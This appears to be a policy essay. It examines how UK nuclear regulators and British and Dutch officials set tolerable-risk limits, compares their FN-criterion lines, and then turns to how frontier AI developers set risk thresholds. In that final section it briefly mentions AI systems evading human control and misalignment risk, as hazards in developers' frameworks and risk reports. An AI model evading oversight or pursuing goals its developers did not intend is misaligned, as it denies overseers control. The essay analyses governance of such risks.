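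The panel had few options because ministers ruled out changes to HSE's framework, its numerical boundaries, the legal dose limits and the model that links dose to cancer. Ministers called the 0.02 mSv figure "overly conservative" but kept the boundary and the model that produce it. They also said the figure leads to safety upgrades with no health benefits, although under that model every reduction in dose brings some benefit, however small.

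The panel could resolve this by letting nuclear inspectors stop scrutinising risks at a higher level than HSE's general boundary. It would then have to explain why inspectors should give a risk from a reactor less attention than the same risk from a chemical works.

The government plans to deal with the legal test using section 15 of the 1974 Act, the main power to make health and safety regulations, and intended to finish by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether it will abolish gross disproportion, since it also promised to define the term. The response states the test backwards, as if the benefit, rather than the cost, must not be grossly disproportionate. Officials told campaigners in May 2026 that there was still no definition of proportionality, according to *NGO Forum* (2026), minutes published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

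The panel missed its June deadline. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late and that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had seen significant progress. The panel does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

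### ONR's draft

Without waiting for the panel, ONR consulted on a new edition of its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge nuclear plants. The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and ONR expects to publish the final text in December.

In its consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed replacing its "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and its "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels". Once a plant meets a focus level, inspectors should not seek further improvements. ONR stressed that these levels are not targets for companies. This is a sensible answer to Fingleton's complaint that companies had treated the old objectives as things they had to achieve, as the name implied.

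ONR also raised several of the figures. The last column below converts the new doses into risk, at 5 in 100,000 per millisievert.

| Who receives the dose | Old value | Draft value | Chance of fatal cancer at draft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person off the site, normal operation | 0.02 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year | 1 in 200,000 a year |
| Employee who does not work with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.5 mSv a year | 1 in 40,000 a year |
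| Person off the site, after a fault | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 1 in 200,000 if the fault occurs |
| Person on the site, after a fault | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 1 in 40,000 if the fault occurs |

The new level for neighbours in normal operation equates to a 1 in 200,000 chance of death, five times HSE's boundary of 1 in a million. ONR said it had considered likely doses around existing sites and modern designs, and how accurately people can measure them. The second of these practical reasons has some merit, because residents gain little from a standard that nobody can check, but neither explains why the risk is low enough. ONR wrote that the risk at the new levels is so low that it would not normally devote attention to anything below them. It did not convert the doses into chances of death or mention that the risk from one of them exceeds HSE's boundary.

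The fivefold increase is less alarming than it sounds because the new level is still a tenth of the legal limit, operators must still reduce doses where reasonably practicable, and inspectors might prevent more harm by spending their time elsewhere. All the revised values concern small doses, and ONR listed no new ones for severe accidents. The danger is that ministers could later adopt Fingleton's direction and treat ONR's new figure as "broadly acceptable". Neighbours could then receive up to five times the old dose without any inspector asking whether a cheap measure would reduce it.

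### Ministers or regulators?

Fingleton wanted ministers to define tolerable risk because the definition reflects how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. He thought government had neglected this question and left regulators to answer it. The history of the 1 in 10,000 limit supports his view, since HSE officials, whom voters could not remove, derived it in a single sentence.

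Ministers can also consider harms that a safety inspector has to ignore. Fingleton calculated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, now under construction, could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year by replacing gas. Burning gas also damages people's health, so delaying a reactor to spare its neighbours a tiny dose of radiation could hurt more people elsewhere. HSE had accepted in R2P2 that government could properly weigh such matters, though HSE itself could not.

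But this argument depends on what the country would use if it built fewer reactors. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), object that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared it with the alternatives, which they consider generally cheaper and faster. Fingleton's calculation holds if a delayed reactor means burning more gas, but much of the benefit disappears if it means building more wind farms and storage. A taskforce on regulation did not have to settle energy policy, but ministers would need to make this comparison before using the benefits of nuclear power to justify a looser standard.

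Stirling and Johnstone also accuse the taskforce of neglecting rare but disastrous accidents and of calling current practice "overly cautious" without evidence that readers can check. The first charge is partly fair, because Fingleton acknowledged that some targets reflect the potential for large-scale harm but examined only the small routine doses in detail. The second is fair. Their brief, which also appeared on nuclear-news (2026), argues that officials have often denied nuclear risks until events forced them to admit them. That is a reason to distrust optimistic accident estimates, but it is weak evidence about the risk from a routine dose of 0.02 mSv. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C told the taskforce in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that regulation was already generally proportionate.

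Lawyers have concentrated on the regulator's independence. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* describes the programme as a rebalancing of competing values, including "strategic direction versus regulatory independence", rather than simply deregulation. The barristers expect the outcome to depend on how regulators, ministers and perhaps the courts resolve those tensions.

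Ministers have a conflict of interest in judging nuclear risk. DESNZ promotes nuclear power and manages the government's shareholding in Sizewell C. Campaigners at its forum say the government has invested £14 billion in the project. Fingleton noted concerns about a similar conflict in placing ONR under a department that promotes nuclear technology, and did not recommend which department should oversee it. Yet he named DESNZ and the Ministry of Defence among the departments that should define tolerable risk.

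The UK government's response added to the problem. It promised "additional action" if the panel's work did not achieve what Fingleton had intended, so a panel decision to endorse the existing targets might not be final. The government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. If ministers have already set a looser standard because of those benefits, and ONR considers them again when it assesses a plant, the same benefits will count twice against the neighbours' safety.

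ONR is also under pressure to show quick results. In March, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, asked regulators to explain within six months how they would change their approach to risk. Mike Finnerty, the chief nuclear inspector, told her successor, John Healey, in September that ONR was streamlining its decisions while keeping strong safety standards, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR's board had seen the danger of losing control of the guidance, and the minutes of its February meeting record that members stressed the need to take ownership of the review and be assertive about it.

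The best arguments on each side are compatible. Ministers could propose a level of risk to Parliament, with their reasons and a comparison of alternatives, and leave ONR to apply it to each plant without interference. So far, however, HSE's boundaries remain in place, an unelected panel is interpreting them, and ONR has chosen the new doses.

### The public's part

Layfield had wanted published risk levels to start a public discussion, but Fingleton had less patience for one. In his covering letter, he warned Starmer that people would tell him to take time to "consider, consult and dilute", and encouraged him to resist. The taskforce did invite evidence twice and met campaign groups. It listed the organisations it had consulted, but not what each had argued, so readers can't see which objections it rejected.

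The government then gave industry a larger role than residents. It promised to consult industry and trade unions on the new legal test, although the test will also determine how much operators must spend to protect their neighbours. It set up a separate panel under Lord Vallance to oversee the reforms, with members from government, regulators, industry and the original taskforce, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026).

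Campaigners had some access to officials through DESNZ's forum. In May they asked what allowance the government had made for women's greater sensitivity to radiation. Officials cited the legal dose limits, which did not answer the question. They had also excluded "settled policy matters" from the forum. Campaigners who wanted to challenge those policies could write to the department, ask their MP or respond to public consultations.

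Anyone could respond to ONR's consultation, and ONR specifically invited members of the public, local authorities and campaign groups to do so. Most of the questions were about whether the draft was clear, modern and helpful to innovation and growth. ONR also asked whether the new dose values had introduced "more proportionate regulation at very low doses". It did not ask in any of the 31 questions whether people near a nuclear site should tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, although a resident could have raised this under an open question.

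MPs also had no new definition to examine when a Commons committee questioned a member of the taskforce and officials from ONR and the Environment Agency in April, a session recorded in the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026).

ONR's consultation was less useful because it closed while the panel's findings were overdue. ONR said it would update its risk framework once it had those findings, so people were commenting on figures that it might change for reasons they had not seen. In 1988 HSE had at least published its figures and reasoning together before asking for comments. ONR has said it is open to revising the principles again after 2026, and it could then consult on the panel's reasoning too.

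## The criteria compared: numbers, justifications and evidence of public acceptance

ONR's draft figure of 1 in 200,000 is the latest of several limits that British and Dutch officials have set since the 1980s. The limits cover different hazards and differ in legal force.

| Yearly limit | What it covers | Legal force | Source of the number | Who decided | People consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
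| 1 in 1,000 | Death of a British worker | HSE guideline | The most dangerous ordinary jobs | HSE | 24 respondents in 1988, over 150 in 1999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Death of a neighbour of one British plant | HSE guideline | A tenth of the workers' limit | HSE | The same respondents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Death of a neighbour of a new British nuclear station | Benchmark for assessors | Barnes's report and what new designs could achieve | HSE, after Barnes | Parties to the Hinkley Point inquiry |
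| 1 in 5,000 | Accident killing 50 or more at one British site | HSE guideline | Estimated risk at Canvey Island | HSE | Over 150 respondents to the draft of R2P2 |
| 1 in 200,000 | Fatal cancer in a neighbour of a British nuclear site in normal operation | Draft level for inspectors' attention | Likely doses and how accurately people can measure them | ONR | Open consultation in 2026 |
| 1 in a million | Death of a neighbour of a Dutch plant | Policy in 1989, law since 2004 | Disputed: sea dikes, road deaths or child mortality | Government, which sent it to Parliament | Unclear |
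| 10⁻³ / N² | Accident killing N or more at one Dutch plant | Policy in 1989, orientation value from 2004 | Rules for LPG stations and a chosen slope | Government, which sent it to Parliament | Unclear |

The British limit on the risk to a person living beside a chemical works is a hundred times higher than the Dutch one. The gap is wider for accidents that kill many people.

### Fifty deaths in Britain and the Netherlands

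HSE's limit for an accident with 50 or more deaths is 2 in 10,000 a year. The Dutch formula gives 10⁻³ / 50², or 4 in 10 million, so HSE's limit is 500 times higher.

HSE published only that one point, so comparing the criteria for other sizes of accident requires assuming a slope. The table uses a slope of −1, as HSE did in its withdrawn guidance for inspectors. The British line is then F = 0.01 / N.

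| Deaths (N or more) | British point extended at slope −1 | Dutch line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

One can also calculate how many people a plant would kill in an average year if its FN curve followed the line exactly. The answer is the sum of F(N) over every value of N, because an accident that kills three people counts once in F(1), once in F(2) and once in F(3). From 1 to 1,000 deaths, the sums are:

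Britain: 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths a year

Netherlands: 0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/1,000²) ≈ 0.0016 deaths a year

That is one death every 13 years in Britain and one every 600 years in the Netherlands, a ratio of about 46. The ratio is larger for disasters. Most of the Dutch total comes from extending the line below ten deaths, although Dutch policy applied it only to accidents that kill at least ten people. For those accidents alone, the totals are about 0.056 deaths a year in Britain and 0.0002 in the Netherlands, a ratio of nearly 300.

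### Why actual safety differs much less

Ben Ale, who had helped to develop the Dutch policy, compared the two systems in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005). He was surprised to find that the results in the two countries were "very similar", both in land use around plants and in levels of risk.

One reason is that most British plants operate well below the British limit. In the early 2000s, HSE estimated the societal risk around all its major-hazard sites. Kevin O'Donnell of HSE reported in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (2009) that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the 1 in 5,000 criterion. *Societal risk seminar* (2009), the programme for an HSE meeting, put the number at about 55. O'Donnell wrote of accidents that could "harm" 50 people, so even fewer sites may have exceeded a limit on deaths.

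British regulators rely on ALARP to bring risks down further than their limits require. John Rimington, who had led the group that wrote HSE's nuclear document, explained this with two colleagues in a report for the Dutch social affairs ministry, *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection* (Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic, 2003). They wrote that Britain does not use its limits as instruments of precise control. Because regulators expect almost every operator to do better than a limit, it can be loose without making plants dangerous.

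Their report also describes a case where a limit did matter. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea in 1988, oil companies still believed their equipment was good enough. HSE made them calculate the risks, and the companies had to accept that workers on some older platforms faced risks far above the tolerable limit. HSE could then insist on expensive changes, such as separate platforms for living quarters.

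Planning rules probably explain much of the similarity between British and Dutch land use. HSE's criteria for new housing are much stricter than its limit for existing neighbours, so a British housebuilder faces restrictions much closer to the Dutch limit than to HSE's general limit.

Neither country has strictly enforced its societal limit, and the two limits count different people. According to Rimington and colleagues, British analysts include workers among the dead, whereas the Dutch criteria seemed to cover only people outside the plant. If an explosion could kill 60 employees but no neighbours, the plant might break the British limit without those deaths counting towards the Dutch one. British practice was not entirely settled, since respondents to a 2007 HSE consultation were still asking whether to count workers.

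The comparison also depends on how each country defines an installation. The British limit covers everything that one company controls on a site. If Dutch authorities treated the same complex as four separate plants, each would get its own allowance. The four together would then be allowed 1.6 accidents with 50 deaths per million years, and the ratio between the countries' limits would fall from 500 to 125.

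Analysts calculate the frequencies in different ways. For planning advice, HSE makes cautious assumptions, including that a site may hold all the hazardous material it is permitted to store, while an operator may use a best estimate for the same site. Ale (2014), in *Better science does not make decisions easier*, recalled that some standard failure rates came from "an afternoon negotiation between experts". Users later forgot the conditions attached to these rates. For example, some claimed a lower failure rate for tanks because they had reduced vibration, although the standard rate already assumed no vibration.

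Rimington and colleagues suspected that the Dutch were more inclined to treat a calculated risk as an objective fact, while the British saw it mainly as the product of a particular model. If so, Dutch officials would have more reason to want a strict limit, and British officials would have more reason to doubt that any limit was a reliable guide to safety.

The choice of limit still matters, although the similar outcomes are good news for people living near British plants. Residents can compare a plant's calculated risk with a published limit much more easily than they can check whether the company has done everything reasonably practicable. Rimington and colleagues wrote that ALARP decisions may depend on agreement between "consenting and mutually respecting parties", by which they meant the company and the regulator, so residents have no part in that agreement.

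### Technical objections to criterion lines

Some specialists think regulators should not judge societal risk by a line on an FN graph. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because the test depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Suppose a regulator uses the extended British line to choose between two designs for a plant. Design A has one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and which engineers expect once in 4,000 years. It fails because the limit for an accident of that size is once in 5,000 years. Design B has possible accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve follows the line exactly without crossing it. Design B therefore passes, although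 it would kill an average of 0.075 people a year, six times as many as design A's 0.0125.

Even plants exactly at the limit can differ widely in the average number of deaths they cause. In a set of slides, *F-N Criterion lines*, the consulting engineer Niels Peter Høj used the same line, F = 0.01 / N. He calculated that a plant with a single possible accident on the line causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, whatever the size of the accident. A plant whose curve touches the line at every death toll causes 7.5 times as many.

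The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines plants. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gave an example with two systems, and the frequencies are reduced here to fit the British line. One plant could have an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years, and another could have an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years. Each is exactly at the limit, so together they should be exactly at the limit for two plants.

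They are not. The combined limit is 0.02 / N, which allows an accident with 10 or more deaths twice in 1,000 years. The pair would have such an accident 1.1 times in 1,000 years, which is 55% of the limit. For accidents with 100 or more deaths, the pair is at 50% of the limit. Every accident could become 80% more frequent and the pair would still pass. If the regulator instead treated the two unchanged plants as one site with a single allowance, the pair would be 10% over the limit for accidents with 10 or more deaths.

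Housing raises a similar problem. O'Donnell warned of "salami slicing" when a measure of risk gives extra weight to large accidents. For example, a council might score each proposed estate by the square of the number of people it would put in danger. One estate of 200 people would score 40,000, but ten estates of 20 people each, assessed separately, would score only 4,000 in total. HSE's planning advice already had a related weakness, because it did not take account of how many people already lived near the site.

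Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise the average harm from accidents. Averages can be added across plants, so the way the plants were divided would no longer matter. Design A would also rank above design B, unless the regulator gave much more weight to some accidents. But somebody would still have to choose the weights, which is the same value judgement as choosing a slope.

Stating the weights openly would at least make an extreme choice easier to notice. Høj calculated what different slopes imply if preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs. With the Dutch slope of −2, an accident with 100 deaths causes about 69 billion francs of harm beyond the deaths, and an accident with 1,000 deaths causes almost 7 trillion. The 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India killed an estimated 3,000 people, according to TU Delft. By Høj's method, the additional harm would be 63 trillion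 francs, well over half of his upper bound for the world's yearly output. This is not a believable estimate of the harm a disaster causes beyond the deaths.

Dutch officials justified the steep slope mainly by the public's apparent aversion to large accidents. O'Donnell cited an HSE literature review that found little evidence of this aversion. People reacted more strongly to accidents that they dreaded, that seemed to warn of future danger, or for which they could blame a company or the government. A separate report for HSE found some support for considering aversion when making decisions, but the balance of opinion was against building it into the calculation. These findings support stricter limits for certain hazards, but not a limit that becomes a hundred times stricter whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold.

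Defenders of criterion lines reply that a line only shows where closer scrutiny is needed. Rimington and colleagues wrote that numerical estimates should be "contributors" to a decision and not "deciders". O'Donnell's team proposed using several lines to sort plants into bands for an initial assessment. O'Donnell pointed out that the shape of an FN curve also shows which accidents contribute most to the risk, which an average alone would hide. The team considered mapping average deaths too, so that planners could see which hectares were most dangerous.

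This is a good defence of drawing FN curves, and a reasonable one of using a line to start an investigation. It is weaker when passing the test ends the investigation, because Design B would pass even though it is the more dangerous of the two. Dutch officials often treated the orientation value as an absolute limit even after the ministry had told them not to, so a regulator can't assume that people will use a line only to start an investigation.

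### Which justifications mattered

Authorities based most of the numbers on comparisons and precedents. The British individual limits started from a comparison with dangerous jobs, while Canvey Island and the Dutch rules for LPG stations served as precedents. The Dutch individual limit was based on a precedent if it came from the dikes, or on a comparison if it came from road deaths or child mortality.

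Officials relied on their own expert judgement to choose the factor of ten, the 50 deaths and the Dutch slope, and nobody has shown that any of these choices follows from technical knowledge. ONR relies on expertise more openly in its draft.

Rimington and colleagues gave a different explanation of the British limits, writing that they came from observing how people "instinctively react" to different levels of risk, such as when they give up a dangerous activity or carry on without precautions. This is a poor description of how HSE derived the public limit in 1992. It also fits imposed risks badly, because people can give up rock climbing much more easily than they can move away from a refinery.

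A fair procedure clearly affected a numerical criterion only at Hinkley Point, where Barnes obtained a stricter benchmark for new reactors. In the Netherlands, procedure became more important after 2004, when authorities had to justify each decision about societal risk. This gave residents reasons for particular decisions but not for the societal-risk line itself.

HSE's 2007 consultation on societal risk shows that a well-publicised procedure may reveal little about the public's view of a numerical criterion. HSE emailed about 6,000 people to notify them, and almost 5,000 people downloaded the document. According to HSE's summary of the replies, *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, HSE received only 94 responses and classified eight of them as coming from members of the public.

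Of the 76 respondents who answered the question, 97% thought that societal risk should play a part in controlling major-hazard sites. HSE had asked which factors should make a societal risk unacceptable, but had not asked how many deaths should be tolerable or how often. A third of respondents wanted a robust and transparent way to calculate the risk, and some asked for more clarity about the acceptable level. Some companies thought it unfair that they might have to pay for extra safety because planners had allowed houses to be built closer to their sites. The replies are decent evidence that people with an interest in the subject wanted a societal criterion, but almost no evidence on whether 1 in 5,000 was the right one.

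Elected politicians mostly endorsed numbers that others had produced, though the Dutch government did put its limits before Parliament. Rimington and colleagues wrote that in Britain the regulator publishes its criteria, consults the public and then applies them unless the government decides otherwise. They accepted that tolerating an imposed risk is "a profoundly political matter". But under this arrangement a limit stands unless ministers intervene, and they may fail to do so simply because nobody has drawn their attention to it.

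### Did publishing the limits change public opinion?

The most relevant British research is HSE's 2003 study *Perceptions of and trust in the Health and Safety Executive*, which found that people trusted HSE without understanding its main functions. The researchers held open-ended discussions, then tested what they had learned in a larger survey of the public. EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) reported that people knew something about HSE's inspections and saw it as willing to raise problems rather than deny them.

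Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues (2004), in *Critical trust*, used the same kind of research, including 30 focus groups, to argue that people often hold ambiguous and contradictory views of a regulator they know little about, which a simple division between trust and distrust misses. The focus groups viewed HSE and the Railways Inspectorate very differently, although the two were related. Weyman, Pidgeon and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring Comparative Ratings and Constituent Facets of Public Trust*, used ranking tasks with 304 British citizens to compare trust in regulators and other groups. This again measured opinions of institutions, not of numerical criteria.

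A later study came closer to asking what would reassure people about dangerous plants. For HSE's *Provision of public assurance that major hazards are properly controlled*, researchers held 12 focus groups in six places between December 2004 and February 2005, and each group met twice. They used the first discussions to list the parts of a regulatory system. HSE staff from four hazardous industries joined the second meetings, and participants scored how important each part was.

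The participants gave highest priority to external checks of safety systems, expert inspectors, and named safety staff inside the companies. They also wanted unannounced visits and penalties for companies that broke the rules. HSE's summary of their priorities includes no numerical limit on risk. Since the list came from the participants' own discussions, this suggests that they cared more about who was checking the plant than about the risk limit it had to meet. That fits Wynne's observation that objectors often doubt the competence of the authorities.

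The participants said they felt confident in the arrangements that HSE staff had explained to them. This is encouraging, but HSE paid for the study and its staff were in the room, which may have made people more polite. The study also had no comparison group that had not heard the explanation.

None of these British studies tested whether learning about a limit changes anyone's mind. Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling a random half of the residents near a plant what the limit is and how officials arrived at it, then comparing the two halves' trust in the regulator and willingness to live with the plant. Rick's evaluation of R2P2 could not answer this question because its participants had a professional interest in HSE's work.

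The Dutch evidence has a different weakness. It predates the limits that the government sent to Parliament in 1989, so it can't show how the public responded to them. Ale cites two studies of how people judged industrial hazards, by Vlek and Stemerding in 1984 and by Stallen and Thomas in 1986, the second of which dealt with the Rijnmond area. Both confirmed the American finding that people weigh several features of a risk and that each person weighs them differently.

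Officials therefore had little direct evidence that people accepted the limits. They mostly inferred acceptance from behaviour, such as people taking dangerous jobs, or from the absence of protest. At Canvey Island, HSE inferred acceptance despite years of protest.

People can protest only against risks they know about. Around 1980, consultants calculated the risks of six installations in Rijnmond and found that the potential for disaster was high compared with the country's flood risks. Industry did not want this to become widely known, and according to Ale, the societal-risk results stayed secret for about five years.

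## Risk tolerances for frontier AI: who sets them and what the older cases suggest

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) promised to set and publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). These risks include a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system evading human control.

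The commitments let a company express its threshold as an estimated risk, as HSE does, or in other ways, such as a model's capabilities. Most companies chose capabilities. Other developers signed later, and in a count made around the end of 2025, twelve had published a framework and six had not. None of the twelve had stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

### Capability thresholds instead of probabilities

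A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, puts a model in a higher risk tier if it can help people who have basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can check whether a model can give such help much more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. But a developer that chooses such a threshold has still decided what risk to tolerate, as the Dutch chief inspector did in 1978 when he allowed two houses 25 to 50 metres from an LPG tank.

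*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from a proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025), who had adapted risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher initially scored each company from 0% to 100% on most of the criteria, a second scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scored highest, at 34%.

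Almost every company scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. These three had at least described the harm they wanted to prevent. The table gives their wording, with OpenAI's taken from its newer framework, and adds the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | How it describes too much risk |
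|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Listed outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | Risk above "moderate levels" |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |
| OpenAI, 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Remaining risk above "acceptable" levels |
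| Anthropic, 2026 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | Risks that the benefits do not justify |

Companies describe the harms fairly specifically, but not the amount of risk they would tolerate. They do use numbers for capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a threshold for a model that speeds up AI research enough to produce a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic has one for AI progress at double the earlier rate. Neither company says what chance of catastrophe it would tolerate at these thresholds.

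Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies explained how they had chosen their tolerances. Almost all companies scored 0% on seeking outside guidance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and industry forums. HSE's 1988 consultation, which drew 24 replies, would probably have scored higher.

These scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company might do more in private, or less than it promised. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped one of the twelve companies write its framework, and Campos co-authored the scoring. Readers can check the main finding, though, by looking for a tolerated probability in each framework.

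### From absolute risk to marginal risk

Several developers judge a model partly by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger that would exist without it. Under its 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate.

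In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research centre GovAI. The aim was to keep catastrophic risk acceptable whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

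Its reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but HSE never had to deal with it. Every chemical works in Britain had to meet the same rules, and a company could not excuse its own leak by pointing to another company's. An AI developer has no assurance that its competitors will have to meet the same rules.

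Marginal risk depends on the baseline a model is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found developers using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs unnoticed. If a test allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, ten successive models can all pass while raising the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level.

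Anthropic built in some protection against this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead.

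The policy also requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) writes that these reports "quantify risk", but their headline ratings are given in words. In February it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "very low". In August it changed this to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company deserves credit for publishing a worse rating of itself. But a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 100,000, and so can't judge whether the risk is low enough.

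### Who decides what is acceptable?

In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks, including criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Each company chooses its own criteria. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company must add a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that people get around, and must report its reasons for going ahead with a model. But it may express its risk estimate as a percentage range or simply as "moderate".

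OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework partly to meet the Code. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Outsiders have no stated level of risk to check that judgement against, though a careful person may well decide this way.

California requires large AI developers to publish risk frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. The fines give companies some reason to keep their commitments, but also some reason to word them vaguely so that they are harder to violate.

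Layfield noticed a similar arrangement at Sizewell, where the electricity board had its own design criteria, but there the inspectorate had separate principles and could refuse a licence. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough, whereas AI developers mostly govern themselves.

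Frontier AI companies also judge the benefits. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" normally make the final decision, and each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In one report, Anthropic spent about four pages on the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company and less than a page on the overall risk-benefit determination. HSE declined to decide whether nuclear power was worth its risks because that was a matter for Parliament and the public, and a company that sells the product has a weaker claim than HSE to decide for everyone else.

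Anthropic accepts that companies should not decide alone which safety arguments are adequate. It writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide, and that in the shorter term auditors or standards bodies might review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

### Proposals for an explicit tolerance

Koessler and colleagues argued early and directly for stating a tolerated risk. A company or regulator would first set a limit, for instance on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage. Analysts would then trace how the model could lead to that damage and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Those would become the capability thresholds, and the company would rely mainly on them when deciding what to release.

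This arrangement is sensible because the risk limit provides a reason for where a capability threshold is set, and no release decision has to rest on one shaky probability. Koessler and colleagues wanted risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. They encouraged companies to start experimenting but thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set the limits.

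Campos and colleagues propose that a company state the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept, then pair each measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work. The company would stop development or deployment if the safeguards fell short. Raman and colleagues (2025) proposed thresholds for a wider set of harms, including deception and discrimination, which are even harder to express as a probability. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms. They also asked whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

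*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 experts in late 2024, and 166 took part. Some of the results bear closely on the British and Dutch cases.

| Statement | Average rating |
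|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between those levels, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
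| The public should have input | 0.66 |
| Risk limits should reflect the risks people take in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts largely endorsed HSE's three regions, including gross disproportion, but were only neutral about inferring tolerable risk from everyday behaviour, as HSE had done to set its numbers. They mildly favoured borrowing limits from other industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more strongly that such limits may not apply to AI (0.82). They were split on whether exceeding a risk limit should automatically block a model.

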